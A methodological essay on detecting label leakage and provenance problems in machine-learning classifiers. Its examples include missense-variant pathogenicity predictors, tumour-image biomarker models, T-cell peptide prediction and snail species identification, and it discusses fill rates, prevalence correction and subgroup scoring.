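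When a classifier uses several predictors, removing every variant they were trained on can leave few for testing. Suppose there are 10,000 labelled variants and five predictors, each trained on a random half of them. Only 10,000 × 0.5⁵, or about 313, would be new to all five. Real training sets share more variants than random halves do, so the loss may be smaller, but it is also possible that no variants remain. *How good are pathogenicity predictors in detecting benign variants?* reports that there was no set of pathogenic variants that the developers of all its tools had left unused, so it bases its main comparison on benign variants.

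When the training set is unpublished, a developer can try to rebuild it from the published method. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* did this for the predictor ClinPred and for the benign training variants of two others, FATHMM and MPC. The researchers then made a test set that excluded the best tools' training variants, but they could not guarantee that their reconstructions were accurate.

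Testing on newer labels, as Ghosh and colleagues did, avoids the need for a list. The relevant date is the training data's cutoff. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of variant classifiers, stresses that overlap depends on how developers built a tool, not on the year they published it. An old tool may have a newer version trained on recent data.

Testing the classifier on later data measures the problem but doesn't fix it. If the upstream developers have released their code, one can retrain their predictor on separate items. Otherwise, it is best to leave its score out. Livesey and colleagues strongly recommend that meta-predictors use only scores from unsupervised predictors, which learn from sequences without disease labels. They also advise against training on private or commercial data if developers can't disclose the variants.

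Some developers have argued for restricting access to scores so that others can't build them into new predictors and confuse later comparisons. Livesey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider secrecy worse, because nobody can independently test a predictor whose scores are unavailable. Their position seems stronger for anyone checking where a field came from, since outsiders can't measure the effect of a restricted score once a licensed user has included it in a new classifier.

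### False records, missing records and lost features

A provenance check depends on accurate records. When Bao and colleagues gave their program a false declaration that named only legitimate sources for a leaking feature, the feature passed. When an agent writes its own code, LeakBench can extract the sources from the code that ran and compare them with the declaration. It still doesn't detect leaks from preprocessing in the agent's code, such as scaling with the average of all patients, unless they appear as a declared feature. It also doesn't check for errors in the label's definition or timing.

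Records can be false without anyone being dishonest. *Architectural good practices for reproducible benchmarking in protein machine learning* (García-Vinuesa, Fernández-Villegas and colleagues, 2026) describes *lineage drift*, in which people update datasets, models and results separately until nobody can tell which version produced what. The paper's minimum record for a dataset includes the source and release, the access date, the filtering rules and the definition of each label. For every file, it adds links to the files it came from and a *checksum*, a code that changes if the contents do. A checksum can prove that a file is the one in the record, but not that the curator filled in the flag before seeing the diagnosis.

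When records are missing, a strict rule makes the opposite error and rejects good features. Bao and colleagues measured both kinds of error on their synthetic data. When their program wrongly flagged 20% of legitimate columns, the repaired model lost 0.7 of them on average, apparently out of four. When it missed 20% of the true leaks, they recorded a residual leakage rate of 0.6. Even a fairly accurate check can leave a leak in place when a table has several. With three leaking columns and independent misses, at least one leak would survive in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of cases.

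The loss could be much larger in genetics. Rejecting every predictor with an unclear history would remove many of AnnotateMissense's inputs, some of which may carry real information about proteins. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* allows a compromise in its strict setting, which excludes a field with insufficient time stamps unless the researchers explicitly state when they assume it becomes available. A developer could report the strict model as the main result and add a second model that depends on the stated assumption. Readers who know the database could then judge whether the assumption is true.

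Running the check before choosing features also helps. In LeakBench, removing the forbidden columns first gave an AUPRC of 0.292, compared with 0.277 for the repair described earlier, which dropped them from a finished selection. The difference is small and comes from ten runs, but it makes sense, because a search that excludes the leaks from the start can select legitimate columns instead.

### Model info sheets

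Researchers need to record the results of the check where reviewers can find them. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed *model info sheets* for this purpose, to accompany any scientific claim that rests on a machine-learning model. Their template has 21 questions covering the scientific claim, the separation of training and test data, the choice of test set and, in the last question, the legitimacy of each feature.

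To answer that last question, authors argue that every feature will be available in real use and is not a proxy for the outcome. The template gives a patient's age as an acceptable feature for diagnosing hypertension, because a clinic can easily obtain it. Its example of a feature to exclude is the use of anti-hypertensive drugs, discussed earlier.

Authors can cover a group of columns with one argument instead of discussing each column separately. The template's example is a model of civil war that uses only data from the previous year. This makes the sheet practical for a table with 303 features, but it can hide the problem with annotation fields. A disease flag from last year's ClinVar release is "data from the previous year", but it repeats the verdict on any variant that curators had reviewed by then. For annotation fields, authors should group columns by who wrote them and state whether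 the writer knew the label.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that model info sheets would have made each error they found in the civil war studies detectable. They already knew about the errors when they judged this, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary reviewer would notice one. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet's answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer can give readers false assurance. But a critic can at least challenge a written claim that a feature is legitimate. Subtle leaks may still go unnoticed in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

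## Checking whether the result holds beyond the curated items

A developer who has carefully justified every column can still be wrong about one of them, and running the classifier on items outside the curated set may reveal the mistake. *Scale check* is a working term for this test, not an established one. The developer counts how often each field is filled in for these items, and checks whether the share classified as positive is plausible given the known prevalence. These two steps come first because they need no new labels. The developer then measures accuracy on items that are unannotated, newer or from another source.

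### Coverage and prevalence among missense variants

Muneeb and Ascher scored 90,643,830 variants, of which 132,714 (about 0.15%) had usable labels. A database flag with a value for every labelled variant and no others would have a fill rate of 100% in the training table but about 0.15% in the full one, so a developer needs to compute every column's fill rate in both tables to see the difference. Default entries have to count as empty, because a column filled with "no" for variants nobody has reviewed looks complete in both tables.

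A large gap in fill rates doesn't prove that a column leaks. *SHIFT* (2026), which predicts the survival of cancer patients from genomic data, reports that 175 of its 197 genomic features were absent from a US group of lung cancer patients. A model that relied on those features would perform poorly there even if all of them were sound measurements. A small gap doesn't rule out circularity either, because databases store precalculated predictor scores, so those columns usually have high fill rates.

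The class balance doesn't carry over to the whole table either. Of the labelled variants, 58% are pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but these are variants that somebody had a reason to review and could classify clearly. The share varies even within ClinVar, where only 46% of the newer variants that Muneeb and Ascher tested were pathogenic. If 58% held for the whole table, about 52 million different missense variants would cause disease.

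The share of items that a classifier calls positive, q, depends on the true prevalence p:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The next table uses the sensitivity of 0.907 and specificity of 0.856 from the newer ClinVar variants. The prevalences are assumptions.

| Share of variants truly pathogenic | Share called pathogenic | Number called pathogenic | Share of those calls that are correct |
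|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.7 million | 6% |
| 5% | 18% | 16.5 million | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 26.9 million | 61% |
| 58% | 59% | 53.2 million | 90% |

Nine in ten of the same classifier's pathogenic calls are correct at the training set's class balance, but only one in four are correct at a prevalence of 5%. Even if no variant were pathogenic, it would call about 14% of them, or 13 million, pathogenic.

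Muneeb and Ascher have published a call for every variant, so anyone can count q and solve for the prevalence it implies:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If q were 10%, p would be negative, which is impossible, so the specificity on the full table would have to differ from the specificity measured on ClinVar. If q were 50%, the implied prevalence would be 47%, and a geneticist could judge whether that is believable. A plausible q is weaker evidence, because a classifier that finds the right number of positives may have picked the wrong ones.

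Probabilities need adjusting as well. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants gives a variant a 90% chance of being pathogenic, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 19 and the probability falls to 32%. This correction assumes that the features have the same distribution within each class as they did in training, which isn't true of a flag that only curators fill in.

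Before anyone relies on genome-wide calls, experts should classify a random sample of them without seeing the classifier's output or the predictor scores it used. If 25% of the pathogenic calls are correct, a sample of 200 will estimate that share to within about six percentage points. Missed pathogenic variants are harder to measure. At a prevalence of 5%, only 0.6% of the benign calls would be wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about one error. Experts will also lack the evidence to classify many variants, and for some of those a laboratory assay would have to replace expert classification.

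### Missing values as a signal

A classifier can learn from whether a value is present, regardless of what the value is. If laboratories run an assay mostly on variants they already suspect, a result might exist for 80% of the pathogenic variants in a balanced training set and 20% of the benign ones. Even if the results were random numbers, a rule that classifies a variant as pathogenic whenever it has a result would be 80% accurate. Outside the curated set, where perhaps one variant in a thousand has a result, the same rule would classify almost every variant as benign.

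A classifier can use the fact that a value is missing even if developers don't add a "missing" column. At each split in a tree, XGBoost learns which branch to send rows with a missing value down. Filling the gaps with the column's average doesn't prevent this, because a tree can isolate the rows with exactly that value.

Statisticians sort missing values by their cause. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) defines values as *missing completely at random* if their absence is unrelated to the data, and *missing at random* if their absence doesn't depend on the missing values, given the values that are present. They are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the missing values themselves, as when a clinic records only abnormal results. These categories help statisticians choose how to fill gaps. For a classifier, it matters more whether the absence will be related to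 the label in the same way when someone uses the model.

Missing values sometimes carry information that will still be available when the classifier is in use. In the company security ratings covered by *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), a missing result means that the checkpoint doesn't apply to that company. The paper also cites earlier work in which modelling the gaps in intensive-care records improved predictions.

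*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes the choice as one between two probabilities that a model can aim to estimate:

P(label | observed values, pattern of missing values)

P(label | observed values)

The version that includes the pattern of missing values uses more information, so it should be more accurate as long as the pattern keeps its meaning. If the pattern changes, the distortion can cancel this gain, while a consistent estimate of the version without the pattern is unaffected. *Prediction with Missing Data* warns that such a change is especially likely when developers avoid gaps in the training data by including measures that won't be available in use. Database tags present a similar problem, since they are complete in a curated table because curators filled them in. The paper recommends choosing the target before designing the model. For annotation fields, the version without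 the pattern is usually safer.

### Blanking annotation fields on held-out items

A developer can imitate unannotated items by erasing the annotations from annotated ones:

1. Train the classifier as usual and keep it fixed.
2. On the held-out items, replace each annotation field with whatever an unreviewed item really has there, such as an empty cell or a default "no".
3. Recompute every feature derived from those fields, including vote counts and averages.
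4. Score the items again at the same cutoff, and compare sensitivity and specificity with the original results.

Retesting a classifier on the held-out items with the annotation fields blanked needs no new expert review, because those items already have labels. This test would have exposed the classifier that relied on a database tag in the one-million-item example. With every tag set to "absent", that classifier classifies all the held-out items as negative, and its accuracy on balanced classes drops from 96% to 50%.

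With the tag blanked, the existing model scores 50%, which is how it would perform if deployed now. Retraining the same classifier without the tag gives 75%, which is what a replacement could achieve. A developer who only retrains may not realise how badly the finished model will behave, while blanking alone may suggest that the remaining columns are worthless when training gave them too little weight.

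The developer has to blank all the fields together, since removing only AlphaMissense and ESM changed little in AnnotateMissense. The blank value also has to match what unannotated items will contain in actual use, because an empty cell may send a row down a different branch from a "no". Blanked items are still items that curators chose, so the test shows only the effect of losing the annotations, not the effect of moving to harder or less familiar cases.

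Hiding values during training can make a model less dependent on them. *MIRRAMS* (2025) masks additional inputs in the training data to simulate unseen patterns of missing values, and adds terms to the training objective that reward predictions that are robust whichever values are missing. *SHIFT* hides features at varying rates and reports that this made its model more robust when most of the genomic data were absent. When the tag is masked, the classifier has to learn to predict from the measurements. However, the masking has to resemble the patterns of missing values that occur when the model is used. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) cites evidence that predictive behaviour changes when the distribution of missing values changes.

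### Columns with values piled up at 0 and 1

If an undocumented column runs from 0 to 1 and most of its values are close to 0 or 1, it may be another model's output, because training a classifier on two classes tends to push its scores towards 0 for one class and 1 for the other. A quick measure is the share of values below 0.05 or above 0.95, which would be 10% if the values were spread evenly.

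Some legitimate columns also have this shape. The conservation score phastCons is the probability that a position belongs to a conserved stretch of DNA, and its values gather at both ends even though nobody trained it on disease labels. Predictor outputs can also have other shapes. FATHMM's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and converting any score to ranks spreads it out evenly. A developer can therefore use the histogram only to decide which columns to trace first.

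Much taller peaks in the histogram for curated items than in the one for unannotated items could be a further hint of an overlap in training data, because a model is often more confident about items it was trained on. However, the curated items might also be easier to classify.

### Scoring tumour predictions within patient subgroups

Accuracy can also fail to hold within the curated data once an auditor splits them into groups. Pathologists grade a tumour by how abnormal its cells look under a microscope. Suppose half of all tumours are high-grade, and a mutation occurs in 80% of those and 20% of the low-grade ones. A program that recognises only the grade has an AUROC of

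0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

because 64% of the pairs consist of a high-grade tumour with the mutation and a low-grade one without it, and another 32% are ties. Within either grade, its AUROC is 0.5. At a hospital where the mutation is equally common in both grades, it would be 0.5 overall.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues looked for this effect in models that predict mutations and other molecular markers from images of tumour tissue. They studied 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The AUROCs below come from their replies to reviewers, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published as the *Peer Review File* (2026). TP53 is a gene often mutated in cancer, and ER is the oestrogen receptor.

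| Marker and patients | All grades | Within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| ER, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, second collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

Dawood and colleagues trained separate models within each grade for TP53 in breast cancer, so smaller training sets may explain part of that drop. A reviewer suggested that differences between patient populations might be responsible instead. They repeated the breast analysis with the 717 White patients alone, and the drop remained. Age and sex also differed little between patients with and without the markers, while grade differed more. The drops persisted with features from TITAN, a model pretrained on 330,000 slides, and when a single network predicted all the markers together, so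 the results don't seem to depend on one kind of model.

In another comparison, a TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in the first collection but 0.36, worse than guessing, in the second. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker link between grade and TP53 in the second collection. Grade alone can't explain it, because a model that used only grade would score 0.5 among tumours of the same grade. Either some other feature must have led to wrong predictions, or the group was small enough for the low score to be due to chance.

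This method is generally weak when groups are small, and Dawood and colleagues pair it with permutation tests. An auditor can shuffle the subgroup labels many times and see how often a gap as large as the observed one appears by chance.

A model that relies on grade can help someone who doesn't know the grade, but a pathologist has usually recorded it already. For some markers, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for grade alone, according to *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, a University of Warwick press release republished by Technology Networks. Confusing two markers can also lead to the wrong treatment. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Doctors treat the mutation with drugs that block BRAF and related proteins, and the instability with immunotherapy. A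 model that merely detects the combination could score well overall and mislead doctors about patients who have only one.

### Adjusting for the source of a peptide

*Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* (Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling, 2026) combines group-by-group scores into a single number. The task was to predict whether a peptide, a short piece of protein, triggers a response from the immune system's T cells. The 35,611 peptides come from viruses, bacteria and human proteins. Some sources have mostly positive labels and others mostly negative ones, so a model that recognises the source can guess the label. The MHC molecules that present peptides to T cells also come in many variants, or alleles, each favouring different amino acid patterns.

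They put peptides into groups that share one source and one allele, calculated the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. A peptide that several alleles can present belongs to several groups. To stop it from counting more than once, they give peptide i the weight

w_i = 1 / (number of groups that contain i)

and weight each group by the sum over its peptides. A peptide in four groups counts as a quarter in each.

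Adjusting for source alone or allele alone lowered the AUROC of their baseline model by 0.06, and adjusting for both lowered it by 0.13. The AUROC fell because the model's scores shifted towards each virus's majority label, upwards for peptides from a herpesvirus with mostly positive labels and downwards for those from vaccinia virus, which had mostly negative labels. The model got most of the minority labels wrong in both viruses. FATHMM's weights produce the same kind of shift towards a protein family's majority label, although the peptide model had to infer the source from the sequence because there was no column for it.

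Next, the researchers tried to make the model forget the source. They trained a second network to identify the source from the model's internal representation, and changed the training objective to

L = L_response − λ × L_source

where L_response is the error in predicting the T-cell response, L_source is the second network's error in naming the source, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main model lowers L by making the source harder to identify. With λ = 10, adjusting for the source no longer changed the score, so that shortcut had gone. But the fully adjusted AUROC was slightly lower than the baseline's, so removing the shortcut hadn't made the model better at the real task. It also overcorrected, giving some positive vaccinia peptides higher scores than positive herpesvirus ones.

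It helped to train on all sources and then continue training a separate copy for each one. This approach suits a laboratory that knows which virus it is studying, but it can't be used for a source with no labelled peptides to train the copy on. When Stadelmaier and colleagues left out one source at a time, the baseline model performed worse on the omitted source, but still better than chance for most sources.

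Scoring each group separately has two limitations. AUROC can't be computed for a group with only positive labels. The software also assigned a default allele to about two-thirds of the longer peptides because it found no good match, so the adjustment can't remove allele shortcuts among them.

### Leakage or a changed population

A developer whose classifier does badly on new items can reply that the items are different. Diseases vary between regions and new hospitals see different patients, so a model can lose accuracy even if it never read the answers from annotation fields. A study of freshwater snails shows how hard it can be to tell these two explanations apart. In *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify 20 species of *Radomaniola*, a Balkan genus whose members look very similar. They had 697 specimens from 31 collection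 sites, and each site had only one species.

A random forest with all the features identified every specimen correctly. So did one that received only the site's coordinates, temperature, elevation and precipitation, without any information about the snail. When Vetter and colleagues removed those fields, accuracy dropped to slightly above 80%. Together the fields identified the site, which was enough to determine the species, even though none of them recorded anyone's verdict. Vetter and colleagues point out that taxonomists use location as evidence, so they kept the country, which narrows down the species without identifying the site. They also removed the backgrounds from the photographs and standardised the snails' size and orientation, because pictures from one site tended to share a scale.

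Vetter and colleagues then tested a neural network, already without the site fields, on six sites that were not in its training data. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and the share of snails whose species was among its top three predictions fell from 99% to 71%. The deleted coordinates can't explain the drop, because the network never had them. The researchers attribute it to biology, as snails of one species differ so much between springs that the network grouped them by site. Specimens of a species missing from the training data also formed their own group.

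Their biological explanation is plausible, but some trace of the photography could have survived the processing. Performance recovered after retraining with a few labelled snails from the new site, which is consistent with both the biological and the photographic explanation. With one species per site, a model can learn which species lives there from a single labelled specimen, whether it recognises the site by the shells or by the lighting. Justus Liebig University Giessen has kept the shells of the snails that weren't dissected, so photographing some of them again under different conditions would be a better test.

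A developer can test a suspect column directly by training one model with the column and one without it on the same rows, then scoring both on the curated held-out items and on the new ones. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| Situation | With the field: curated → new | Without the field: curated → new | Gain from the field: curated → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field leaks, and the population is the same | 0.95 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.80 | +0.15 → −0.02 |
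| The field is sound, and the population changes | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.70 | +0.15 → +0.15 |
| The field leaks, and the population changes | 0.95 → 0.66 | 0.80 → 0.70 | +0.15 → −0.04 |

The drop in score for the model without the field measures how much harder the new items are. If the field's gain persists on the new items, population shift accounts for the fall in the other model's score. If the gain disappears, the field was contributing something that exists only in the curated set. Both models score the same new items, so the developer can resample those items to estimate a margin of error for the difference between the models.

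Published studies, such as the one on AnnotateMissense, often report only half of the results in this table. Vetter and colleagues tested the network without the site fields at new sites but did not test one with them. The new items also have to suit the test. Variants that entered ClinVar last year are newer, but curators selected them too, and the developer has to score them using the database tags they had before curators reviewed them.

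A gain that disappears at a new hospital doesn't prove leakage by itself. A sound laboratory test would also stop helping if the new hospital rarely ordered it or used a badly calibrated machine. In either case, the developer would be right to drop the column from that hospital's model, but only the column's history can show whether the original score was inflated or the measurement didn't work at the new hospital.
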